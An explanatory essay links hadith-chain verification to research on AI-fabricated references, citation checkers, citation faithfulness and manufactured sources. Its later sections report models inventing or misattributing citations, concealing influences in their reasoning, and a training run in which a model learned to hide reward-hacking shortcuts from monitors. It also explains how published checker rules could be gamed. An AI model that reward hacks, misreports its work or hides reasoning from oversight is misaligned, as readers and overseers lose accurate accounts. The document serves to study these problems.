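HadithRank, a scoring system by Ikram Hawramani, applies rules like Hooper's to whole networks of hadith chains. Hawramani (2019), in *Mathematical Hadith Verification With Information Theory*, gives an ordinary trustworthy transmitter a reliability of 0.6. The system multiplies the reliabilities of transmitters in sequence, which Hawramani confusingly calls the "weakest link" principle. The chance of error for *n* witnesses side by side is *p*ⁿ, where *p* is the chance that one witness is wrong. Two ordinary trustworthy witnesses therefore have a 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, chance of error and a score of 84%.

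Hawramani compares two witnesses, each wrong 40% of the time, to two guards at a door, each asleep 40% of the time. A thief gets in only if both guards are asleep, which happens 16% of the time. That calculation works for the guards, but we already know that the witnesses agree, so we can exclude the cases in which one is right and the other wrong. On a yes-or-no question with even starting odds, both are right 36% of the time and both are wrong 16% of the time. Given that they agree, the chance that they are right is 36/52, or about 69%. With 100 equally likely answers, as in McGrew's lottery, it would be over 99%. So even if *n* witnesses are independent and each is wrong with probability *p*, *p*ⁿ is generally not the chance that a claim they agree on is false.

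HadithRank accounts for shared transmitters that the chains name. If a hundred chains all name the same man as a transmitter, the score for that part of the network cannot exceed his reliability. But it can't account for a transmitter whose name somebody left out. In the earlier example of spread of chains, A, B and C all credited the teacher T with a report that A had invented. HadithRank would give A's chain alone a score of 36%. Adding the chains from B and C would raise the score to 56%, although all three rest on A's invention.

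Hawramani also chose the reliability of 0.6 rather than measuring it, trying different values until the scores were well spread out and matched an informed reader's intuitions. Hawramani calls the choice a matter of "utility and convention". That is a reasonable way to design a ranking, but it doesn't support Hawramani's claim that the laws of nature forbid more confidence than the score allows. *An Analysis of the Probabilistic Verification Method*, a critique of the approach under its earlier name, also objects to uniform reliability rates.

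The choice of 0.6 greatly affects the results. HadithRank gives 21.7% to a hadith in which Muhammad tolerates music and 4.7% to one that condemns it, so Hawramani calls the first 4.6 times as strong. If each transmitter's reliability were 0.9, the second hadith would score 53% and the first could score at most 81%. The first would still rank higher, but it would be at most 1.5 times as strong.

Raja uses a similar rule for corroboration and takes its appearance in both hadith and AI pipelines as evidence that the comparison between them is sound. But both authors are applying a standard result about independent errors, which explains why they agree.

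### How the cost of forgery helps

The ceiling of 1/*f* assumes that a fabricator who makes one chain can make the rest without added difficulty. If each chain is difficult to forge, every additional chain makes fabrication less likely, and there is no ceiling. Suppose the chance of a fabricator is still 5%, but the fabricator has only a 50% chance of producing each chain after the first. The chance of getting three chains through fabrication is then 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.0125. The ratio for three chains rises from 19.6 to about 74, and belief rises from 69% to 89%.

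Al-Azami objected that mass forgery needed too much cooperation. In effect, he was claiming that these further chains were hard to produce, whereas spread of chains would have made them easy to produce.

The risk of exposure also helps by deterring forgery. If a forger would gain 10 by succeeding and lose 100 by getting caught, forgery is worth the risk only if the chance of getting caught is less than one in eleven. If a heavy penalty, such as the hadith critics' permanent exclusion of known liars, reduced *f* from 0.05 to 0.01, the ceiling would rise from 20 to 100, and the highest possible belief in the example would rise from 69% to 92%.

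An added requirement makes a report better evidence only if it is harder to meet for false claims than for true ones. Demanding a longer list of names doesn't do this, since an honest transmitter has to remember them while a forger can make them up. Comparing the report with other students' reports is better, because it mainly threatens people who invent things. But it works only if the forger has a reputation to lose and the checker has evidence that the forger did not write. An AI system that can produce a hundred supporting pages with little more effort than one, and publish them under disposable names, avoids most of the work and most of the risk to its reputation. Against such a system, the ceiling of 1/*f* applies again, and *f* is probably higher.

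## How often do AI systems invent references, and do checkers find them?

Most AI models that write references from memory invent between a tenth and a half of them, and a few invent nearly all. Models that search the web invent fewer sources, but they often cite real pages that do not support the claim. Automatic checkers catch most invented references but also flag many genuine ones. Researchers have tested the checkers mainly on careless errors, which are easier to find than fabrications designed to pass a check.

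### References written from memory

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten commercial models without search tools for references in four academic fields. Naser requested "recent and influential" works in some prompts and "seminal and foundational" ones in others. A program looked up all 69,557 citations in three scholarly databases and scored each from 0 to 100 on how closely its title, authors and year matched a real work. Naser's main results count any citation that scored below 80 as hallucinated. The table also shows results for a cutoff of 65.

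| Model | Hallucinated (cutoff 80) | Hallucinated (cutoff 65) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

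The lower cutoff probably gives a better estimate of the true rate of invented references. Naser had an AI model with web search check 75 of the citations that scored between 65 and 79, and it found that 71 were genuine. Most of the failures at the higher cutoff are therefore real works with some details wrong. Only 6% of those failures resembled no indexed work.

Naser compares these results with a 2023 study by William Walters and Esther Wilder, who checked 636 references by hand. They found that GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. Progress since then has been uneven. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini did much better than GPT-4o-mini, but Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 did worse than Haiku 3.5 at both cutoffs.

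Most of Naser's ten models are small and cheap, but larger models also had high fabrication rates in tests. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports rates from 10.2% to 98.4%. The five models that came out in 2026 made up the reference in 35.3% of their responses and got every detail right in 31.8%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, partly because it answered only about half the prompts. If the 10.2% is a share of all prompts, about one in five of the references it gave was invented.

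Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, tested three chatbots in March 2026 with browsing switched off. They asked each chatbot for ten recent references on each of ten topics in neurocritical care and explicitly told it not to fabricate any. Two specialists checked all 300 references. DeepSeek-V3 had invented 8% of its references, GPT-5.3 27% and Grok-4 50%. Grok-4's rate varied widely by topic, from none of ten references on refractory intracranial pressure to nine of ten on brain monitoring.

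Failure rates also vary by field. At the higher cutoff, Naser's models failed on 27% of citations in AI and language processing, 39% in biomedicine, 42% in climate science and 50% in structural engineering. Asking for recent works instead of classic ones raised every model's failure rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. Both patterns fit Naser's explanation that models invent more references when their training data contains less of the relevant literature.

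None of the models Naser tested gave a formal citation unless the prompt asked for one, but that may be changing. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compares models from 2025 and 2026 on research mathematics without internet access. The newer models cite far more, so they give more fabricated references per answer, even where the fabricated share has not risen. *ResearchMath-14K* conjectures that developers now train models with search tools and reward them for citing what they find, and that without the tools, the models keep citing and make up what they would have retrieved.

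Agreement between models can help identify real references, because independent mistakes rarely match in detail. In Naser's data, 16.5% of the titles that only one model gave were in the databases, compared with 87% of those from two models and about 96% of those from three or more. But models can share a mistake, and those from the same developer had far more titles in common. The non-existent McKinsey report behind EY's loyalty figure appeared in two separate documents, so it might have passed this test.

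### Systems that search

Deep research agents are AI systems that run many searches and write a long report with citations. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) examined the links that two such agents and eight ordinary models with search gave in answer to 100 research questions. They counted a link as hallucinated if the page did not load and the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine had no copy of it.

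By this definition, the share of invented links ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research agent. Together, the two deep research agents invented 10.7% of their links, and the eight search models invented 4.8%. The agents' combined rate mostly reflects the Gemini agent, which supplied nearly three quarters of their links. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight search models.

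Rao and colleagues regard their rates as lower bounds, partly because they left out pages that block automated visitors. But the method can overcount, since a real page that disappeared before the Archive saved it would look invented. Comparisons with Naser's figures are rough because an invented link is not quite the same as an invented reference.

In a second test, Rao and colleagues gave three search models 2,177 questions written by experts in 32 fields. The share of dead links, whether invented or expired, ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

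Unsupported citations are a much bigger problem for these systems than invented ones. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested deep research reports from 14 models. For the strongest models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to relevant content, but only 39–77% of citations passed the test of factual accuracy. A reader who only checks that a few links lead to relevant pages could easily miss this. Separately, a page that supports a claim may not have been used to produce it.

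### Invented references in print

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and four colleagues audited about 2.5 million biomedical papers for a letter to The Lancet. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 cited a work that did not exist, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

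The University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references* reports that a team including the university found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In one paper, 18 of the 30 references were fake. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, and some of the fabricated references had spread to other articles and to systematic reviews that inform patient care.

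The audit probably missed many cases. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), it covered papers with about 126 million references but verified only the 97 million that had a DOI (a permanent identifier for a document) or a PubMed number. In Seifi and Seyfi's test, 54% of the fabricated references had no identifier.

A second 2026 study, by Zhao and colleagues, estimated a far larger number, about 147,000 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone across four collections of papers. Zhao's team counted references whose titles matched nothing in the major databases and looked for a rise above the rate from before language models. This method can detect fabricated references that have no identifiers, but it also counts real works whose titles an AI has garbled. Topaz's team used AI to separate fabrications from formatting differences. The studies cover different papers,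 but the difference in method probably explains much of the gap.

Reported rates are higher at computer science conferences. GPTZero scanned the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and confirmed 100 hallucinated citations in 53 of them (about 1.1%). Each of those papers had already passed review by three to five experts (Neralla, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Hallucination Detector*). ACL, the main conference on computational linguistics, found citations to non-existent literature in more than 100 papers that it had already accepted for 2026.

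Estimates for ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference, differ widely. GPTZero scanned 300 of about 20,000 submissions and published 50 cases, each from a different paper, or one in six of the papers it scanned. The conference's chairs rejected 647 submissions for fabricated references, or about one in thirty. GPTZero sells the tool it used and may have had a broader definition or an unrepresentative sample. The chairs' figure may be too low, because authors withdrew more than 5,000 submissions.

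### How a checker works

A full check of a citation has five steps. In *Source or It Didn't Happen*, Li, Lin and Ma (2026) built and tested CiteTracer, a system that shows how the first three steps can work.

1. Parse the reference, which means splitting it into title, authors, venue, year and identifiers. CiteTracer reads the text from a PDF and then has a second model compare it with an image of the page. Fixed rules extracted authors correctly in 86% of cases, and adding a language model raised this to 98%.
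2. Query databases. CiteTracer first consults its own stored records, then follows any link in the reference, then queries eight scholarly sources, and finally searches the web. It stops as soon as it has enough evidence that the reference is real.
3. Match the fields. CiteTracer accepts harmless differences such as initials and abbreviated journal names, and reports which field is wrong. It has a separate category for cases it cannot settle, such as an author who appears as Kate in one place and Katherine in another.
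4. Open the work and see whether it concerns the right subject.
5. Test whether the work supports the claim.

| Step | What it can catch | What still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Parse | Placeholder authors, dates in the future | Any plausible reference |
| Query databases | Works that do not exist | Inventions that closely resemble a real work |
| Match fields | Real titles with false authors, mixtures of several works | Accurate references to irrelevant works |
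| Open the work | Works on another subject | Relevant works that lack the claim |
| Test support | Unsupported citations | After-the-fact citations and manufactured sources |

Many products stop after the third step, in which comparing the authors matters most. Neralla and colleagues ran their checker on GPTZero's 100 citations from NeurIPS. It labeled 66 as likely hallucinated, 28 as partial matches and 6 as verified. The 28 partial matches had titles nearly identical to those of real papers, but their authors hardly ever matched. Comparing only the first author is not enough, because the models in the 26-model biomedical study often kept the right first author and invented the others.

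An identifier alone is weak evidence that a reference is real. In Seifi and Seyfi's test, three of the 85 fabricated references had an identifier that led to a real publication. A checker that only tests whether the DOI works caught 22% of the false references in HALLMARK, a collection of references for testing checkers.

AI models have the most trouble with the fifth step, judging whether a source supports the claim. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight models as judges of citations, and their F1 scores on this step ranged from 0.65 to 0.75. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of relevant cases that a test finds with the share of its findings that are right. The differences between the models were within the margin of error, so the results don't show that more expensive models do better. The test was deliberately difficult, since only 18% of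 its citations were supported.

### False alarms

CiteAudit is both a collection of references for testing checkers and a checker itself. In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) made 2,500 false references by altering real ones and mixed them with 3,586 genuine references. They also collected a second set of 467 false and 2,889 genuine references from actual manuscripts and scholarly records. The table shows how four checkers did on each set.

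| Checker | False references caught, generated set | Caught, real set | Genuine references flagged, generated set | Flagged, real set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 78% | 0% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 75% | 94% | 26% |
| GPTZero | 72% | 72% | 17% | 47% |
| CiteAudit's own system | 97% | 95% | 4% | 5% |

GPT-5.2 flagged none of the genuine references in the generated set, but flagged 1,379 of the 2,889 in the real set. Shi and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the real set to ambiguous and incomplete references. CiteTracer's results support this. It wrongly called 34 of 1,023 genuine references hallucinated when it received clean database records, and 69 of 1,015 when it read the references from a PDF.

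Shi and colleagues argue that the generated set is a good stand-in for real cases because GPTZero caught the same share of false references in both. But GPTZero's false alarms nearly tripled between the two sets, and those of the two general-purpose models changed even more, one rising and the other falling. A test on generated references is therefore a poor predictor of how often a checker will wrongly flag honest authors' references.

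The F1 score of CiteAudit's own system fell from 0.959 on generated cases to 0.838 on real ones, mostly because false references made up 41% of the generated set and only 14% of the real one. The same error rates produce a lower F1 score when false references are rarer. If the real set had contained 41% false references, the system would have scored about 0.94.

GPTZero's accuracy here is far below the 99% that the company claims. However, Shi and colleagues were comparing it with their own product, and researchers disagree about what counts as a false reference. If an author cites a real paper but names the wrong conference, some checkers treat it as a hallucination and others as a slip.

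Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) found in *HALLMARK* that changing this definition changes which checker ranks first. Their collection has 2,526 references and 14 kinds of error. The next table shows some of their results. The last column gives the share of flags that would be correct if 2% of references were false, a rate Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference.

| Checker | False references caught | Genuine references flagged | Flags that are correct |
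|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with databases | 97% | 48% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 3% |
| Two-stage system | 99% | 4% | 35% |

The two-stage system first runs a rule-based program by Kim and colleagues, then sends only the uncertain cases to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Kim and colleagues treat the system's result as an upper bound on its performance because they developed the program alongside the test. Even at that upper bound, about two in three flags would be false alarms.

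Giving GPT-5.1 access to databases helped it catch more false references but also increased its false alarms. Kim and colleagues found that it tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it. Each database covers only part of the literature, so a paper's absence from one is weak evidence that it does not exist. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only if all the databases lack it or if its details contradict a record.

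Recent papers cause more false alarms, because a model may not have seen them in training. GPT-5.1 flagged 76% of genuine papers from 2024 and 2025 as invented, compared with 41% in the main test, whose genuine papers are mostly from 2021 to 2023. Databases can also be slow to add new papers.

False references can be much rarer than 2% in published papers. Topaz's team found about one in every 24,000 references. A checker that wrongly flagged only 1% of genuine references would have produced about 970,000 false alarms in that audit, or roughly 240 for each fabrication the team found.

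ICLR (2026) checked the references in its 19,525 submissions with a program that searched several databases and the web. The chairs say the program had "a significant false positive rate", but ICLR did not publish the rate. For example, the program flagged references to papers in other languages when authors had translated the titles into English. At least three people therefore reviewed every paper with flagged references before the chairs could reject it, and authors could appeal.

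### When the writer can adapt

These tests mostly measure carelessness. The sets of real fabrications are also biased towards easy cases, because they leave out any fabrication that got past the checker used to build them. CiteTracer flagged 796 of 807 fabricated references from the rejected ICLR submissions and marked the other 11 as uncertain, but ICLR's own program had already found all of them. Neralla and colleagues' 100 citations came from GPTZero's checker.

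Carelessly invented citations contain signs that a writer could remove. Naser trained a program to recognize hallucinated citations from their text alone. Given one hallucinated and one real citation, it rated the hallucinated one as more suspicious 88% of the time. The hallucinated ones had fewer authors, for instance, and only 5% of them used "et al.", compared with 22% of the real ones. A writer who knew this could add more authors. The program did worse on citations from models that were not in its training data, and its success rate fell to 67% for Kimi K2.5.

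Published scoring rules can help a fabricator too. Neralla and colleagues' checker gives the title 60% of the weight, the authors 25% and the journal 15%, and marks a reference as verified if it scores at least 80 out of 100. If a reference has no authors or journal, the checker uses the title's score in their place. An invented title that is 85% similar to a real one would therefore score 85 and pass if the writer left out the authors and the journal. Nobody seems to have tried this, and a human reader might well notice the missing details.

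HALLMARK includes some references that its creators wrote by hand to evade particular checks, such as an invented paper with the DOI of an unrelated one. But they wrote these in advance, rather than revising them repeatedly until a checker passed them.

Rao and colleagues come closest to testing a writer that adapts. They built a tool that reports whether a link works and, if not, whether the page ever existed. They let three models use it while answering 435 questions, so that each could check its links and replace the bad ones. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The much smaller GPT-5-nano called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged. After up to 14 rounds of correction, 7.5% of its links were still dead.

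The experiment shows that a capable model can use a checker's verdicts to almost eliminate the fault that the checker detects, while a weaker model cannot. The models were trying to help, and for an honest writer this is an improvement. But the tool tests only whether a page exists, so a model could pass by replacing an invented link with any working page, even one that doesn't support the claim.

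A model may also adapt during training, without seeing the checker. If people or programs reward answers that look well supported without opening the sources, the model may learn to produce convincing citations whether or not they are real. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) proposes a test that compares versions of the same model from successive stages of training. The test includes questions that have no correct citation, so any citation the model gives must be fabricated. It also trains a scoring model on only the surface features of citations, to see whether that model scores the output of later stages higher.

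The easiest way to get an unsupported claim past today's checkers is still to cite a real paper. If the citation details are accurate and the paper is on the right subject, the reference will usually pass the first four steps. Only the support test remains, and AI judges are least reliable at that step.

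## Does a genuine citation show where an AI's claim came from?

A genuine citation shows where a reader can find support for a claim, but not where the model got the claim. A model may take an answer from its training and then cite a document that supports it. When researchers changed a fact in the documents they gave to six small models, the models kept the original answer in 1% to 16% of cases, usually with a citation. Models' accounts of their own reasoning and searches also leave out things that influenced their answers.

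Wallat and colleagues call a correct citation faithful only if the model relied on the cited document, and they show why this is hard to check. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Germany and gives it two documents, one stating that Berlin is the capital and one praising Berlin's night life. If the model cites the first, it may have taken the answer from there, or it may have already had the answer from training and picked the document that agreed. The output is the same either way, so a reader could tell that the answer didn't come from the cited document only if the model cited the second one.

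Researchers use "faithful" inconsistently. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) applies it to any citation whose source supports the claim, but Wallat and colleagues would call such a citation correct. A high faithfulness score may therefore be no evidence of where the AI got the claim.

### How an answer can come before its source

A language model stores many facts in its numerical weights as it learns to predict text. When someone asks a question, a search program may add documents to the prompt, and both the documents and the stored facts then influence the answer. The citation doesn't necessarily point to whichever of them determined the answer. Some systems are designed so that the model writes an answer without citations, and a second search then looks for pages to support it.

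This resembles the backward growth of hadith chains, in which somebody later credited an existing saying to a better authority. But the hadith chain was itself the evidence, so a Companion's name adds nothing if he never said what a jurist attributed to him. By contrast, an encyclopedia article that names Berlin as the capital is evidence for the claim whether or not the model used it, and the reader can open it. People also cite sources for things they already knew. A doctor who has known a dose for twenty years may look up a reference only when writing the dose down for others, and the reference can still be good.

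### Planting words and changing facts

In a 2024 experiment, Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents. They took a short phrase from one of its answers, pasted it into a different document and asked the question again. The model cited that document for the phrase 57% of the time if it was relevant but previously uncited, compared with 12% if it was a random document. These percentages include only the answers that repeated the phrase, which were 63–70% of the total. Across all trials, the 57% would fall to roughly 36–40%.

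The Joker example comes from a repetition of this experiment on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. As a control, Khan and Bhuyan checked how often the model would have cited the altered document without the planted words. In their main test, it never did. On three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, between 9% and 15% of citations followed the planted words, compared with 3% on a set of web pages. In another version, they planted the words in documents that the model had already cited for something else. It cited 79–90% of these afterwards, but it cited all of them without the planted words, so the high rate doesn't show that the words attracted citations.

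Planting tests how a model chooses its citations, which is not quite the same as testing where its answers come from. The model could have learned who played the Joker from the Heath Ledger article and then cited the wrong document. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that the citation may have a more innocent explanation, since the altered document did contain the words of the answer and the prompt had told the model to answer from the documents.

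A more direct test is to change the fact itself. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the model's answer and its documents. They replaced it with a false one throughout the documents and asked again. A model that gives the false number has used the documents, while one that repeats the original must be answering from memory, because the original no longer appears anywhere in the prompt.

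| Model | Kept the original fact | Of those answers, how many cited a document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 50 of 56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 66 of 70 |

The four larger models cited documents about as often when they answered from memory as when they used the documents. Larger Qwen models tend to answer from memory more often, but Llama does so more often than a Qwen model nearly twice its size. All six models are far smaller than the leading commercial models, so we can't be very confident that this trend extends to those.

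The rates also depend on how far the new date is from the original. Qwen2.5-7B kept the original date in 4.6% of cases when the researchers moved it by two to five years, and in 16.3% when they moved it by more than a century. A model that rejects an absurd date may still have read the document and relied on it before the change, so the small edits probably give the fairer estimate. The test can also understate the role of memory. If a model adopts the false date, the document could override its memory, but memory may still have contributed to the original answer.

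About a quarter of Qwen2.5-14B's answers gave both the date in the document and the date from the model's memory, and flagged the source as apparently wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as based on the documents, although human reviewers often attributed them to memory. Such answers are more useful than an ordinary citation because they show the reader where each date came from.

### Can a checker tell the difference?

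Abbas and colleagues also tried a standard program for judging whether a passage supports a statement. For all six models, its scores separated answers from memory and answers from documents no better than chance. They attribute this to a model answering from memory and then citing a passage that agrees with its answer. That explains the result well for ordinary documents but not for their own test, because they had removed the original date from every document. The cited passage therefore contradicted the answer, and the program did not detect it. A careful person would have caught those contradictions, but couldn't catch an answer from memory when the document is unaltered, because the passage really does support the answer.

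A better signal came from comparing the probabilities that the model assigned to possible dates with and without the documents. Given one answer from memory and one from the documents, this method identified the one from memory 79% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. But it mostly detects what a model knows rather than where its answer came from. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the tested facts without documents, but when given an altered document, it followed the document in 191 of those cases. When Abbas and colleagues used the method to flag suspicious citations, at least 55% of the flags were wrong.

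### Training can weaken the link to the documents

A model can become more accurate while relying less on its sources. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, studied on-policy distillation, in which a small model writes answers while a larger one guides it. They tested the small model on questions about research papers, then changed the decisive fact in each paper and asked again.

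| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the original papers | 49.0% | 52.4% |
| Correct on the altered papers | 44.5% | 39.2% |
| Initially correct answers that stayed the same after the change | 20.1% | 35.8% |
| Declined to answer when the evidence was missing | 22.0% | 14.4% |

After this training, the share of unchanged answers rose by about 5 percentage points on questions where the untrained model had the weakest preference for the original answer, and by about 20 points where it had the strongest. This suggests that the training made the model rely more on its prior beliefs. Someone who measured only the first row would miss this and call the training a success.

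Xu and colleagues partly reversed the effect by training on pairs of papers that gave different answers to the same question. The share of unchanged answers fell from 35.8% to 25.9%, and accuracy dropped by half a percentage point. Showing the larger model the decisive passage during training worked even better, but someone had to mark that passage first.

Training a model only by rewarding correct answers doesn't seem to improve its choice of citations. Khan and Bhuyan compared Qwen2.5-7B with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it this way. None of the agents chose citations measurably better than the original model, and one did slightly worse on the web pages. The study would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points, so a smaller benefit is still possible.

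### What models report about their own work

When a model describes how it reached an answer, it gives a chain of sources for that answer, with only its own account to support each step. Researchers can test part of this chain by asking a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

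A 2025 study by Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young (2026) ran a similar test on twelve open-weight models in *Lie to Me*. They acknowledged the hints at rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did.

The models in Young's study write out their reasoning before giving a final answer. A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it in what they tell the user. Final answers may also be too short to mention everything. In either case, someone who reads only the final answers sees far fewer acknowledgments.

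These rates are rough. Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall figures up to 12.9 percentage points apart. How often a model acknowledges a hint can also vary widely with the kind of hint. In a logic-puzzle study that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A single reliability grade, like those the hadith critics gave, would hide this variation.

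Models also misreport what they did. VERITAS, a 2025 study cited by Khan and Bhuyan, examined two of the search agents that Khan and Bhuyan tested. It found that the agents' reasoning did not always match their searches or the information they retrieved. Models can also invent quotations as evidence. Rao and colleagues mention that Perplexity's system fabricated reviews and attributed them to named doctors.

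When a system with web search cites a page, readers naturally assume that it found the page by searching. Dead links offer indirect evidence about whether it did. Rao and colleagues found no archived copies for any of the roughly 110 dead links from four OpenAI models, so the pages probably never existed. If so, the models cannot have visited them. By contrast, 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent were to pages that had once existed. One would expect this if the agent searched a slightly outdated index, but Rao and colleagues could not inspect the search systems to confirm it.

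Repairing citation links can make them more misleading about where a claim came from. In Rao and colleagues' test of their link checker, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote its answer first and tested the links afterward, so any replacement page it found during testing could not have been the source of the answer.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) proposes a stricter test for research systems made up of several agents. The test compares what each agent wrote with everything that agent received, and checks whether the citations in the output match those in the input. This can show that a source reached the agent, provided the agent did not write the log of its own inputs, but not that the source affected the result.

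### What happens when training penalises candour

In October 2026 Google disclosed the results of a small training run that was not part of any production model. The company analysed the run to estimate how training affects a model's written reasoning. The run penalised the model for openly discussing reward hacking, which means earning a high score through a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. The results are in a passage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

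The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. Over the same period, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in its solutions. If those features track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. Anyone who monitored the run by searching the reasoning for those words would have reported a large improvement while the problem got worse.

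A model can avoid a penalty for admitting to shortcuts either by giving them up or by no longer mentioning them. The second is easier if the shortcuts still earn a high score. Google attributes the model's silence about shortcuts to the penalty because mentions of them stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the scoring process could not see the reasoning.

But hiding the reasoning from the scorer doesn't guarantee an honest record. Young reports that Chen and colleagues studied models that had learned to exploit hints when trained for correct answers, and found that the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. The training could reward models for using the hints even if they never disclosed it.

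Google's run concerned reasoning, but the same incentive could apply to citations. If people rate answers more highly when every sentence has a supporting source, a model will score better by attaching a matching page to a claim it had already formed than by disclosing that it had no source. Hadith transmitters had a similar reason to fill gaps in their chains once critics rejected incomplete ones.

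### Does origin matter if the support is sound?

To judge whether a claim is true, readers often need only a trustworthy document that supports it, and how the model found that document doesn't matter. A reader who can follow a proof or look up the wording of a statute loses nothing if the model found the source after producing the claim. Such a citation may even be stronger evidence. If the model learned the answer elsewhere and then found an independent document that agrees, the claim has two sources instead of one. But the model may well have learned the answer from the same document or a copy of it, in which case there is still only one source.

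The reply is weaker when the reader cannot judge the document. Wallat and colleagues give the examples of law and medicine, where documents are complex and checking them takes expertise. The reader is then partly trusting that the model based its claim on the evidence.

When documents disagree, the strength of a citation as evidence also depends on how the model chose it. Suppose five independent documents answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 80% of the time. If a document picked at random supports the claim, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4, which raises even odds to 80%. But suppose the model picks an answer first and then looks for any document that agrees. If the answer is wrong, at least one of the five will still support it 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). If the answer is right, at least one almost certainly will. The ratio is then about 1.5, which raises even odds to only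 60%. With twenty documents, the ratio falls to about 1.01, so the citation provides almost no evidence, even though the document is genuine and says exactly what the model claims. A reader can avoid being misled by checking what the other documents say.

Where a claim came from also matters when the facts change. Someone who updates a company's price list expects its chatbot to quote the new prices. If it has been answering from memory while citing the list, its citations will look correct until the list changes and the chatbot keeps quoting the old prices. When a journal retracts a paper, anyone correcting the work based on it needs to know which conclusions depended on the paper and which merely cited it.

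Sometimes a claim is about where a result came from. If a model reports that it ran an analysis and got 0.8, a published paper with the same result may show that 0.8 is correct, but it cannot show that the model ran the analysis. If the model took the number from the paper, a scientist who counts its report as a replication would be counting the paper's result twice.

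## What if the cited sources were themselves manufactured?

A manufactured source can pass every step of a citation check, because the page exists, concerns the right subject and supports the claim. In experiments, a single planted page was often enough to get a false claim into a chatbot's answer when the web contained little else on the subject. The best remaining evidence against such a page is in records the fabricator cannot edit, such as web archives or a journal's full list of papers. In nearly all the documented cases, people planted the source deliberately. There is hardly any evidence of AI systems planting sources to support their own claims.

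### An invented eye disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a condition called bixonimania to show students where chatbots get their information. It supposedly causes sore eyes and pink eyelids after too much screen time. According to Smithsonian Magazine, her team began in early 2024 with two blog posts and two papers on a preprint server, a site for research that hasn't been peer-reviewed.

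The papers contained clues that they were fake. The lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", his university and its city do not exist, and the methods section admits that the whole paper is made up. Chatbots still suggested the invented disease, bixonimania. Osmanovic Thunström recalls in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that they first suggested conjunctivitis or allergies, and mentioned bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and brought up screens.

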